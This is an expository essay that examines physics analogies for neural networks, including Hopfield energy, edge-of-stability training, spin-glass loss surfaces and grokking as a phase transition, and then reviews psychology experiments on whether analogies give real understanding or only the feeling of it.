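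| | Total the unit receives | Units 1, 2, 3 | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1, 0, 1 | 3 |
| Unit 1 updates | (1 × 0) − (3 × 1) = −3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Unit 2 updates | (1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1 | 0, 1, 1 | −1 |
| Unit 3 updates | (1 × 1) − (3 × 0) = 1 | 0, 1, 1 | −1 |
| Unit 1 updates | (1 × 1) − (3 × 1) = −2 | 0, 1, 1 | −1 |

When a unit switches, E changes by minus the change in the unit's state, V, times its total input. A unit turns on only if its total input is positive and off only if it is negative, so every switch lowers E. Three units have only eight possible states, so E must eventually stop falling, and after that no unit switches.

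Physicists use the same formula for energy in the Ising model, which describes a set of small magnets that can each point up or down. The weight then measures how strongly two magnets tend to line up. Magnets have the values 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, so an exact translation also needs an outside magnetic field at each magnet. The comparison was useful to Hopfield because physicists already knew that magnets with random couplings have many stable states, and a memory needs one stable state for each item. In his simulations with 100 units, the network almost always kept five stored items intact. With 15 items, it reproduced only about half with fewer than five errors.

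E is not a physical energy. It isn't measured in joules and is unrelated to the electricity a computer uses to run the network. Yet the claim that E never rises is exactly true, and one can prove it without mentioning magnets. The comparison is a purely formal analogy, and it fits Hempel's argument that explanations can do without the source of an analogy. The formula also correctly explains why the network settles, although E does not push the units into place, since each unit responds only to the total it receives.

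The result requires the units to update one at a time and the weights to be the same in both directions. Suppose only unit 2 is on and all three units update at once. Units 1 and 3 each receive 1, so both turn on, and E rises from 0 to 1. Next they each receive 1 − 3 = −2, so both turn off, and the network repeats this cycle forever. When Hopfield gave 30 units random weights that differed by direction, the network usually still settled, but sometimes it alternated between two states or wandered among a few similar states. He observed that unequal weights affect E much as heat affects a set of magnets, by adding random changes to the downward trend.

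Most present-day networks do not meet these conditions. Hopfield's results depend on connections that run back and forth between units, whereas in an image classifier the numbers pass through the layers once, in one direction, and the network never settles into a stable state. It would be false to say that the mammogram classifier finds a low-energy state when it labels an image. Theorists still study networks that store memories as Hopfield's did. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) includes them among the simplified models that researchers are learning to solve, and traces the physics of machine learning back to Hopfield and others in the 1980s.

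### A ball rolling downhill

Physical descriptions of present-day networks are mostly about training, where the loss, a measure of the network's error, plays the role of energy. If each possible setting of the weights is a point on a map and the loss is the height of the ground there, training resembles a ball rolling down into a valley.

Simon and colleagues extend this comparison into a proposal for a new science, which they call learning mechanics. Forces move a body through space, and gradients, which give the slope of the loss in each direction, move a network through its possible weights. A body comes to rest at a low point of potential energy, as a network does at a low point of the loss. They also mention an obvious difference, that a body moves continuously and a network in separate steps. Another difference is that a ball gathers speed. In plain gradient descent, the simplest training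 method, each step depends only on the slope at the current point, so a ball sinking through thick syrup would be a better comparison. (Some other methods do add momentum.)

The separate steps matter more than one might expect. Take a single weight *x* and the loss ½λ*x*², a valley whose curvature is λ. The slope at *x* is λ*x*, and gradient descent subtracts the slope times a step size η:

new *x* = *x* − ηλ*x* = (1 − ηλ)*x*

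Each step multiplies *x* by 1 − ηλ, so after *t* steps *x* is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its starting value. It approaches zero, the bottom of the valley, only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1. For a positive λ, that means λ must be less than 2/η, which is 20 when η is 0.1.

| Curvature λ | 1 − ηλ | *x* over the first three steps | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | Falls |
| 15 | −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | Falls |
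| 20 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | Stays the same |
| 25 | −1.5 | 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 | Rises |

At a curvature of 25, each step overshoots the bottom and lands higher on the other side than it started. A ball never does this, and in syrup it would sink to the bottom however steep the valley was.

The loss of a network with many weights has a different curvature in each direction, and the largest curvature is called the sharpness. The textbook advice was to choose a step size η small enough to keep the sharpness below 2/η. But Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that during full-batch training, where every step uses all the training examples, the sharpness kept rising until it reached 2/η. It then stayed at or just above that value for most of the remaining training.

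In one experiment, the step size was 0.01, so the limit was 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to swing from side to side in the sharpest direction, further each time, as in the last row of the table. After about 215 steps the loss jumped. But the swings stayed bounded, and the loss began falling again, though unevenly. In another experiment, the team cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training. The sharpness had been level at about 200, and it immediately started to rise towards 300. This is good evidence that the step size had been holding the sharpness down.

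For one standard image classifier, the team calculated that training would take at least 16,622 steps if it stayed below the limit. With a step size of 0.16, which put the limit at only 12.5, training took 329 steps. Someone who pictured training as a ball sinking smoothly into a valley would be wrong about how networks learn at any practical speed.

### Why the swings stop growing

The formula ½λ*x*² treats the curvature as fixed. In a network, the curvature changes from place to place, and Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that this is what prevents disaster. A small example gives the idea. Let the loss be ½*sx*², where training adjusts both *x* and the curvature *s*. The slope in the direction of *s* is ½*x*², which is positive on both sides of the valley. Each step therefore lowers *s* by ½η*x*², and larger swings lower it faster. With a step size of 0.1,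 training that starts at *x* = 1 and *s* = 21 goes as follows:

| Step | *x* | *s* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 21.00 |
| 5 | −1.52 | 20.63 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 19.92 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 18.78 |

The swings grow while *s* is above 20. By the tenth step they have pushed it below 20, and then they shrink.

In a real network something also keeps raising the sharpness, so the cycle repeats. Damian and his colleagues describe it with two equations, in which *x* is now the size of the swing and *y* is the sharpness minus 2/η:

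new *x* ≈ −(1 + η*y*)*x*

new *y* ≈ *y* + η(α − ½β*x*²)

α measures how strongly ordinary training raises the sharpness, and β how strongly the swings lower it. Damian and colleagues note that, with a change of variables, one can turn these into the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey. The swings correspond to the predators and the sharpness to the prey. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, analysed another simple function with the same behaviour and proved why training on it ends with a sharpness close to 2/η.

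When several directions are unstable at once, the swings become too complicated to follow one by one. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, averaged them out. They derived an equation for a smooth path that goes downhill on the loss but also has a penalty for sharpness:

rate of change of the weights = −η(slope of the loss + ½σ² × slope of the sharpness)

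σ² is the average squared size of the swings. When only one direction is unstable, just one value of σ² keeps the sharpness at 2/η, so the theory does not need to measure the swings in order to predict them. The derivation is informal, but its predictions were accurate for several kinds of network. The actual weights stayed close to the predicted path, whereas they drifted steadily away from the path of smooth descent on the loss alone.

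So a true description of full-batch training does resemble a ball in syrup, but it describes the average path and includes a force that does not come from the slope of the loss. It also shows that, for many networks, the simpler picture of smooth descent on the loss is a good approximation until the sharpness reaches 2/η. The ball analogy is more like the ideal gas law than the water-pipe analogy, because researchers can calculate where it goes wrong and correct it.

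Another idea from physics carries over exactly to smooth descent. When a continuous change leaves a system's laws the same, some quantity is conserved. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight *a* and then by a second weight *b*. Doubling *a* and halving *b* leaves every output the same, and the corresponding quantity that smooth descent conserves is *a*² − *b*². Each ordinary step changes this quantity slightly, multiplying it by 1 − η²*g*², where *g* is the slope of the loss with respect to the product *ab*. Simon and colleagues list similar conserved quantities for much larger networks.

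Nearly all practical training uses mini-batches, which are small random samples of the training examples. As *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) points out, every step then uses a different loss, so there is no single landscape for a ball to roll on. The sharpness often stays below 2/η, and the loss can go up and down for reasons unrelated to the limit. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, extended the two equations to this case and derived how far below the limit the sharpness should settle:

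gap = ηβσ² / 4α

Here σ² is the random variation between mini-batches in the sharpest direction. This noise widens the swings, which reduces the sharpness. Halving the mini-batch size roughly doubles the noise, so it should double the gap if α and β stay the same. In their tests on three kinds of image classifier, the measured gaps agreed with the formula.

According to Simon and colleagues, theorists have proved that the sharpness rises in networks without non-linear functions, but nobody yet has a quantitative explanation of why it rises in realistic networks.

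### Networks as spin glasses

A ball on a hilly landscape can get stuck in a high valley, but large networks don't get stuck in this way. People who trained them noticed that different random starting weights led to about equally good results. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to explain this by comparing the loss to the energy of a spin glass, a magnetic material whose atoms point in irregular directions because the couplings between them are random.

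The comparison starts from a fact about networks that use ReLU. One can write the output as a sum over all the paths from an input to the output. A path contributes its input multiplied by every weight along the way, or nothing if some unit on it outputs zero. In a network with *H* layers of weights, each contribution therefore contains *H* weights. A certain kind of spin glass has an energy of the same form:

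network: sum over active paths of (input × *w*₁ × *w*₂ × … × *w*_H)

spin glass: sum over groups of (random coupling × *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*_H)

Each *s* stands for an atom's spin, the direction of its magnetism. Choromanska and her colleagues needed several assumptions to turn the loss into exactly this energy, and they admitted that these might be unrealistic.

| Assumption | Real networks |
|---|---|
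| Every path starts from its own independent random number | All the paths from one dot of a picture start from the same number |
| Every path is equally likely to be active, whatever the input | The input and the weights determine which paths are active |
| A few distinct weights, spread evenly, could replace all of them | Many weights are redundant, but nothing guarantees an even spread |
| The squares of the weights add up to a fixed number | Ordinary training does not fix this sum |

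Mathematicians had proved that in a very large spin glass of this kind, nearly all the local minima (the bottoms of valleys) lie in a narrow band just above the lowest possible energy. If large networks were similar, it would hardly matter which valley training ended in. To check this, the team trained 1,000 networks of each of five sizes to recognise handwritten digits. The results varied less among larger networks, just as they varied less among larger simulated spin glasses.

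This is rather weak support for the comparison, because many kinds of system vary less as they grow, and the team had to rescale the losses before comparing them. *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020), which extends the mathematics beyond ReLU, also describes the original assumptions as very strong.

A more demanding test is to compare how the two systems change over time. In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018) made this comparison between four networks and a spin glass whose spins interact in threes. They recorded the loss and how far the weights moved between two points in time.

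The two systems behaved similarly in the early stages. Both slowed down as they descended and showed what physicists call ageing, in which a system takes longer to change the longer it has been running. The slowing probably came from a growing number of directions in which the ground was almost flat. It did not seem to come from climbing over ridges between valleys in either system.

In the later stages, the networks' loss fell almost to zero, its lowest possible value, and the ageing stopped, whereas the spin glass stayed well above its lowest energy and kept ageing. Reaching that energy would have taken it an exponentially long time. Choromanska and her colleagues had inferred from their theory that finding the lowest point of a large network's loss would be just as infeasible, but this did not hold for these networks.

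Baity-Jesi and his colleagues then cut one network from 10,000 hidden units to ten. The loss no longer reached zero, and the weights moved much like the spins in a glass. The comparison seems to fit networks best when they are too small for their task, although people introduced it to explain why large ones succeed. Like the old explanation of why light bends in water, which gave the right angles but the wrong speed for the light, the spin-glass theory was right about the result and wrong about the cause. Large networks seldom end up with bad results, but their loss landscape differs from the one the theory described.

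*Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) reports that in more recent work, researchers no longer derive explicit links between networks and spin glasses, and instead use spin glasses as a convenient place to study gradient descent on complicated landscapes. That is a sensible use, but they still have to check that what they learn about descent also holds for networks.

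### What makes a change a phase transition

When water freezes, a small change in temperature produces a large change in the whole system. Physicists call this a phase transition, and people have borrowed the term to describe neural networks that suddenly learn something. In physics, the term requires more than a steep curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states two requirements. There must be an order parameter, a measurable quantity that is small in one phase and large in the other. The change must also become sharper as the system grows, and perfectly sharp in the limit of infinite size.

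A simple calculation shows why size matters. Suppose that a substance of N molecules can be in phase A or phase B, and that conditions favour A by an amount *h* for each molecule. The advantage of A grows with the number of molecules, and the rules of statistical mechanics give

probability of A = 1 / (1 + e^(−N*h*))

| | *h* = −0.1 | *h* = 0 | *h* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 molecules | 27% | 50% | 73% |
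| 100 molecules | 0.005% | 50% | 99.995% |

The change is gradual with ten molecules but already abrupt with a hundred, and a glass of water has about 10²⁵. If a curve is steep but equally steep at every system size, physicists call the change a crossover.

They also distinguish first-order from continuous transitions. In a first-order transition, such as freezing, the order parameter jumps and both phases can coexist. The old phase can also persist after conditions stop favouring it, as when very pure water stays liquid below 0 °C. In a continuous transition, such as a magnet losing its magnetism as it warms, the order parameter falls to zero without a jump.

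### Delayed generalisation

The best-known candidate in neural networks is grokking. Researchers train a small network on a task such as clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 8 makes 5. They show it some of the possible sums and keep the others for testing. The network soon gets all the training sums right but does no better than chance on the test sums. Much later, its accuracy on them suddenly rises to nearly 100%.

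The jump alone does not prove much, because a network gives the answer with the highest score, so a gradual change inside it can produce a sudden change in accuracy. Suppose the right answer's score rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.6 while the best wrong answer's score stays at 0.5. The network is wrong until the scores cross and right from then on. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends an order parameter other than the accuracy being explained. Also, the usual graph plots accuracy against training time, whereas a phase transition in physics is normally a response to a change in conditions, such as temperature.

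The strongest evidence for a real transition comes from simplified networks that theorists can analyse mathematically. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel's model of a two-layer network that learns clock arithmetic. They found a first-order transition, with a jump in the order parameter and a mixture of the two phases. Their simulations also showed hysteresis, meaning that the network's state depended on the side from which it approached the transition.

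A 2026 theory accounts for the delay as well. According to *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the network is trapped in a poor phase, as very cold water can be trapped as a liquid, until random variation between mini-batches shakes it loose. The theory gives a formula for the waiting time τ, where B is the size of the mini-batches:

ln τ is proportional to B/η

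If nothing else changes, doubling B should therefore roughly square the waiting time, turning 1,000 steps into a million. Deliberately trapping a simple network reproduced the delay and the sudden jump. That network was linear, however, and the paper presents the effects of batch size, step size and depth in the usual grokking experiments as predictions still to be tested. The explanation is also in some tension with Baity-Jesi and colleagues' finding that ordinary training does not involve crossing ridges. Both could be right, since the networks in that study learned to classify pictures and did not show a long delay, but evidence that the ridge exists is needed to support the claim that grokking is an escape over one.

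Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, addresses the question of size by comparing networks of eight sizes. Wang measures how bursts of change in the gradients spread, and uses this to calculate an effective dimension that rises past 1 when the network begins to generalise. Because this measure comes from the gradients, it avoids the problem with accuracy. But Wang concludes that the network is in a critical state like those some physicists find in earthquakes, which is different from a first-order transition like freezing.

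Other researchers deny that there is a transition at all. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) sorts the competing claims, including the claim that grokking resembles the slow relaxation of glass. Molten glass stiffens as it cools, without passing through an ordinary phase transition. The paper argues that a long delay followed by a sudden improvement fits more than one of these accounts. To decide between them, it proposes changing the system's size in a controlled way, measuring something inside the network, and ruling out a smooth crossover before asking which kind of transition it is.

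Other researchers explain grokking by what the network learns. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarises work by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who found that networks trained on clock arithmetic develop circuits based on waves, and by Ziming Liu and colleagues, who attribute grokking to a more compressed internal description of the task. These findings do not rule out a phase transition. Knowing how the molecules of ice are arranged doesn't tell us whether water freezes abruptly, or vice versa.

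Testing for a phase transition is harder in a network than in water because a network can be made larger in several ways. Engineers can add units to each layer, add layers or use more training data, whereas a larger body of water is just more of the same. Simon and colleagues explain that even the effect of adding units depends on how the starting weights shrink as the layers widen. Under one rule, the inner workings of a very wide network hardly change during training, while under another they change a great deal and the network learns features of its task. A jump might become sharper under one rule and not under the other, so anyone who says that grokking is a phase transition has to specify which limit they mean.

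If the jump passed such a test, calling it a phase transition would no longer be an analogy. The definition of a phase transition does not depend on water or molecules, and physicists already apply it to magnets as well as liquids. A network with a suitable order parameter and a change that sharpened without limit would have a phase transition in the same sense. The simplified networks that Rubin and colleagues analysed seem to qualify, but it is an open question whether the networks in which people first saw grokking do.

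## Whether analogies produce understanding or only the feeling of it

Someone who hears that electric current is like flowing water may feel that she understands circuits. Páez would judge whether she does by what she can do with the comparison, such as answering what-if questions correctly. Experiments can therefore test his claim that analogies give people understanding. Psychologists have run such experiments since about 1980, mostly on students learning science.

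### Tanks of water and crowds of mice

Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, asked whether people who talk about electricity as flowing water reason with the comparison or only use its vocabulary. They studied two common analogies. In one, current is water in a pipe. In the other, it is a crowd hurrying along a corridor, and a resistor is a narrow gate.

Their test questions were about adding a second battery or resistor to a simple circuit, either in series (one after the other) or in parallel (side by side). The effect on the current is often surprising.

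| Circuit | Current, compared with one battery and one resistor | Comparison that makes this easy to see |
|---|---|---|
| Two batteries in series | Doubles | Two water tanks, one on top of the other: twice the height gives twice the pressure |
| Two batteries in parallel | Stays the same | Two tanks on the same level: the height and pressure are the same |
| Two resistors in series | Halves | A crowd that has to get through two gates in turn |
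| Two resistors in parallel | Doubles | Two gates side by side, which let through twice as many people |

The water analogy should give the right answer for resistors too, since two narrow pipes side by side carry more water than one. But people who picture a resistor as an obstacle tend to think that two obstacles must reduce the flow more than one, however they are arranged. One person in an interview made this mistake with the water analogy, switched to a crowd analogy when the experimenter suggested it, and quickly got the right answer.

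In the first experiment, 36 high-school and college students who knew little physics answered the questions and then said how they had pictured electricity. Gentner and Gentner analysed the answers of 15 students who had kept to one picture throughout. Seven had pictured a fluid and eight had pictured moving objects. As predicted, the fluid group did better with batteries than with resistors, and the moving-objects group did the opposite. Gentner and Gentner call the difference statistically significant, but with 15 people in two groups, the test statistic has to reach 4.67 to meet the usual standard, and theirs was 4.53. The students had also chosen their own pictures, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

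The second experiment avoided that problem by teaching each of 18 students one of three comparisons. Five read about water from a raised tank, six about water driven by a pump, and seven about a crowd of mice urged on by a loudspeaker. The table shows how often each group gave the answer described.

| Answer | Tank | Pump | Mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two resistors in parallel: at least as much current as with one | 70% | 58% | 93% |
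| The same circuit, marked on a scale: more current than with one | 40% | 50% | 71% |
| Two batteries in parallel: same voltage as with one | 40% | 33% | 64% |
| The same circuit, marked on a scale: same voltage as with one | 20% | 33% | 86% |
| Parts in series: same current all the way round | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The students who learned about mice did best with resistors, as expected. The difference in the first row is statistically significant, but that row includes "the same" among the good answers when the current doubles. On the stricter measure in the second row, the difference could be due to chance.

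The prediction about batteries failed. The students who learned about tanks should have done best, but they did worse than those who learned about mice. Gentner and Gentner found the reason when they asked the students about water itself. All three groups correctly answered only about a third to two-fifths of the questions about their own source. In later interviews, even college-educated people thought that water flows strongly out of the tank and weakens on its way round the pipes. They made the same mistake about current, so their reasoning by analogy may have been sound.

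This complicates one of the best examples of a true analogy, in which a student learns from water pipes that the first of two lamps does not use up the current. The comparison supports that conclusion, but none of the students who had read about the pump marked the current as the same all the way round, and only 40% of those who had read about the tank did. Frigg requires people to know an analogy's source better than its target, and a lifetime of using taps does not guarantee this.

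The experiments are good evidence that an analogy can affect which mistakes people make, although the samples were very small. They do not show that analogies help more than a plain explanation would, because every student in the second experiment learned an analogy.

### Seeing that an analogy applies

Experiments that Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak began in 1980 provide stronger evidence that analogies let people do something new. They gave students a problem in which a patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

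About one student in ten thought of this unaided. Others first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined so that only small groups can pass safely, so he sends small groups down several roads at once. About three in ten of these students then solved the medical problem. When the experimenters hinted that the story might help, about three-quarters solved it.

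The hint contained no information about rays or tumours, so many students already had everything they needed but did not use it until told to. The rise from one in ten to three-quarters shows how much an analogy can help, but the students gained an idea for a treatment, which is different from understanding why something happens.

According to Gentner, later studies also found that people tend to remember cases that look like the present one rather than cases that share its structure. Critics objected that memorising stories for an experiment is unlike ordinary life, so Trench and Minervino (2015) used popular films that people had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. They described a new situation and asked people to argue a point about it by analogy. When the situation matched the film in both its underlying relations and its surface features, 70% drew on the film, compared with 30% when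 only the relations matched. People with more expertise in a subject are better at finding cases that match only in structure.

Teachers can make up for some of this. Gentner cites evidence that comparing two cases helps people find the pattern the cases share and use it later, and that eight- and nine-year-olds understood day and night better when the lesson pointed out what corresponded to what. These results fit Khalifa's argument that a person who only sees a resemblance would benefit from learning the general pattern behind it.

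### Why the feeling is a poor guide

People often judge an explanation by whether it gives them a sense of understanding. The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that this sense is no guide to truth, because it comes partly from overconfidence and hindsight bias. People are surer of their answers than their record justifies. Once they know how something turned out, they also tend to think they could have predicted it, so a story that leads up to the known outcome seems more convincing than it should. A follower of Ptolemy could feel as sure as any modern astronomer that he understood why Mars reverses its path across the sky. Trout concluded that the feeling indicates real understanding only when the explanation behind it is accurate.

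The best-known evidence of this kind of overconfidence also dates from 2002. *Do Analogies in Geoscience Textbooks Inflate Judgments of Understanding?* (Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley, 2025) describes 12 studies in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices, such as toilets and sewing machines. Participants then explained in writing how a device works and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell considerably, and fell further after a question about the mechanism. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People were less overconfident about facts and procedures, and more overconfident about devices that were familiar or had visible parts. The sources of analogies are often familiar and visible too.

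Part of the fall in ratings may have other causes. People asked how well they understand a zipper may at first think of what it does and how to use it. When Silk-Eglit and Kurtz directed people to think about how things physically work instead, people's first ratings were closer to how well they could explain those things. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three experiments in which trying to explain one thing also lowered people's ratings of their knowledge of other things. After trying to explain a zipper, for example, they said they knew less about how snow forms. Thinking about zippers doesn't reveal gaps in a person's knowledge of snow, so some of the fall is probably a general loss of confidence.

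The illusion also returns easily. When Rozenblit and Keil's participants read an expert's explanation, their ratings of their own understanding rose again, sometimes above their starting level. Rozenblit and Keil took this as a sign that participants had understood the explanation. Griffin and colleagues doubt it, because students in their experiments greatly overestimated how well they had understood textbook passages.

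These findings support Trout's claim that a feeling of understanding is not enough, but they don't show that the feeling is worthless. The students in Griffin's experiments were most confident about weathering, groundwater and earthquakes, and on average they also scored best on those topics.

### Confidence after reading an analogy

If familiarity produces a feeling of understanding, an analogy with something familiar might produce the feeling without the understanding. Griffin, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *Analogies in Geology Textbooks May Create Illusions of Understanding*, showed 76 students 28 sentences about geology, with or without the analogies that textbooks used for them. The students rated how well they would understand a short text on each subject. The average rating was 3.24 out of 5 with the analogies and 2.62 without. In the group that saw the analogies, students who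 knew the everyday objects in them better gave higher ratings, but this link was not clear in the other group.

The first of the 2025 experiments found a similar result with 61 students and 37 statements. One statement said that magma rises through denser rock, and the version with an analogy added that oil rises above vinegar in the same way. The average rating was 3.45 with analogies and 2.96 without, and none of the statements received a lower average rating with its analogy. But these ratings were predictions about a text the students had not read, and neither study tested whether the predictions were right.

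In the second 2025 experiment, another 54 students read six textbook passages of about a thousand words each. The passages contained the same statements, with or without the analogies. After each passage, the students predicted how many of five questions they would get right, and they later took the tests.

| | Effect of including the analogies |
|---|---|
| Predicted scores | No difference overall |
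| Test scores | No improvement; somewhat lower for weathering and for uplift (the rising of land) |
| Overconfidence | No difference overall; higher for weathering |

Both groups overestimated their scores, by an average of 1.19 questions out of five. For weathering, students who had read the analogies overestimated by 1.07 questions and the others by 0.23, mainly because the analogy readers scored lower. Griffin and colleagues suggest that a few familiar objects may have little effect in a long explanation. They also point out that students who only skim a chapter may read it much as the first group read isolated sentences.

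So the evidence does not support a general claim that analogies raise confidence more than comprehension. According to Griffin and colleagues, the earlier article *Reading an Analogy Can Cause the Illusion of Comprehension* (Wiley and Jaeger, 2015) also found no general rise in confidence, despite its title, and any overconfidence came mostly from poorer understanding.

Analogies can mislead people in a less obvious way. A student preparing for an exam needs to know which topics she understands least so she can revise them. Suppose she predicts scores of 4, 3 and 2 on three topics and gets 2, 3 and 4. Her average prediction is right, but she will revise the wrong topic. The correlation between her predictions and her scores is −1, where +1 would mean she had ranked the topics correctly. In studies of this kind, the average correlation is usually about 0.27.

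Wiley, Jaeger and colleagues (2018), in *When Analogies Harm*, measured this correlation in three experiments. The texts compared, for example, the eye to a camera and blood circulation to a city's plumbing. Afterwards, the students in the first two experiments said how they had judged their understanding. Nearly two-thirds had relied on superficial signs, such as whether the text was interesting or easy to remember. The others had used signs such as whether they could explain the main ideas.

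| Experiment | Students | Effect on test scores | Judging which texts they understood best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: with or without analogies | 83 | None | With analogies, students who used superficial signs did worse than those who did not |
| 2: the same, with analogies woven into the text | 98 | Analogies raised scores | As in experiment 1; students who used superficial signs also did worse with analogies than without |
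| 3: analogies for everyone, with instructions on how to judge | 100 | None | Better when students had to ask whether they could explain the process |

In the first two experiments, students who read analogies and relied on superficial signs tended to do worse on the topics they thought they had understood better (the average correlation was negative). In the second experiment, the analogies improved comprehension but also misled some readers about how well they had understood. The third result is weaker because it was significant on only one of the three measures of accuracy.

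Some of this research can fairly be criticised for using poor analogies, but they were typical. Griffin and colleagues cite a survey of seven geology textbooks and sets of online materials, which found 874 analogies, 81% of them presented without explaining what corresponds to what. *Effects of instructional analogies on illusions of understanding in Introductory Geoscience*, a summary of continuing work by Wiley, Griffin and colleagues, reports better results from fuller comparisons. One textbook compares a spreading ice sheet to honey poured on a plate. The fuller version adds that the honey is too weak to build up into a column, so it flows outwards into a wide, thin layer. Comparisons like this, together with pictures, improved both students' understanding and their judgement of it, whereas the simple analogies did not improve understanding. The pictures and the additional explanation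 may account for some of the improvement.

Only a comparison with an equally full explanation in plain words can show what an analogy itself contributes. *Like a coin spinning in the air* (2026) made this comparison in a representative sample of 1,167 people from the Dutch population, who read a news article about a new quantum computer. Some versions explained a quantum phenomenon with a metaphor, some explained it without one, and some did not explain it. Both kinds of explanation improved understanding of the phenomenon, but the metaphors had no advantage over plain words. People who received either explanation felt that they understood the article less well than those who received none. This supports Trout, since understanding improved while the feeling of it declined, although the feeling concerned the whole article and the understanding concerned only one phenomenon in it.

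### Explanations of AI systems

None of these experiments used an analogy to explain a neural network, and the user studies that Páez cites tested a different kind of explanation. In a 2020 experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues, saliency maps helped people notice some features that a network was sensitive to but did little to help them predict its answers. For example, a person might learn from a map that the network had used a horse's legs and still not know how it would classify a picture in which grass hid them.

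In van der Waa and colleagues' 2021 experiments, a system advised people with diabetes on their insulin. Explaining the advice with rules or examples didn't help people predict it, but did make them more likely to follow it, even when it was wrong. An explanation that persuades people without helping them predict the system could therefore do harm, especially when the advice concerns insulin doses.

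These results do not count against analogies. A saliency map or a rule describes the system itself and leaves most of it out, so it has no source like the water in the pipes. Its weakness in these experiments was that it concerned a single decision. Someone can know accurately what mattered in one case without knowing how the factors combine in others. The results do count against a simple form of Páez's proposal, on which developers could give up explanation and expect understanding to be easier to provide. (Páez himself prefers surrogate models of the whole system.)

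Even good predictions may not be enough. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, distinguish accounts on which success at a task is what understanding consists in from those on which it is only evidence of something inside. They imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations and is right on 83% of a test. The other calculates it from the formula

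distance = ½ × *g* × time²

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula ignores air resistance, and this program is right on only 76%. Someone who judges by the score would say that the first program understands falling objects better. Someone who looks at how the programs work could prefer the second, because it represents how distance depends on time.

The same problem arises for people. A bank clerk who has seen thousands of a network's decisions might predict the next one well from memory, but have no idea what would happen if the bank changed the network. Testing her on new kinds of applicant or asking her what the network would do if an engineer altered one of its parts would help reveal this.

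A direct test of Páez's claim would use questions like that. One group could read that a network's units are like nerve cells sending signals, a second could read the same facts about the units and their weights without the comparison, and a third could read neither. Researchers would then ask all three groups what happens to the network's answer when an engineer sets one unit to zero. If the first two groups did equally well and better than the third, Páez would be right that a description in terms of nerve cells can help people understand a network, but the comparison itself would have added nothing.
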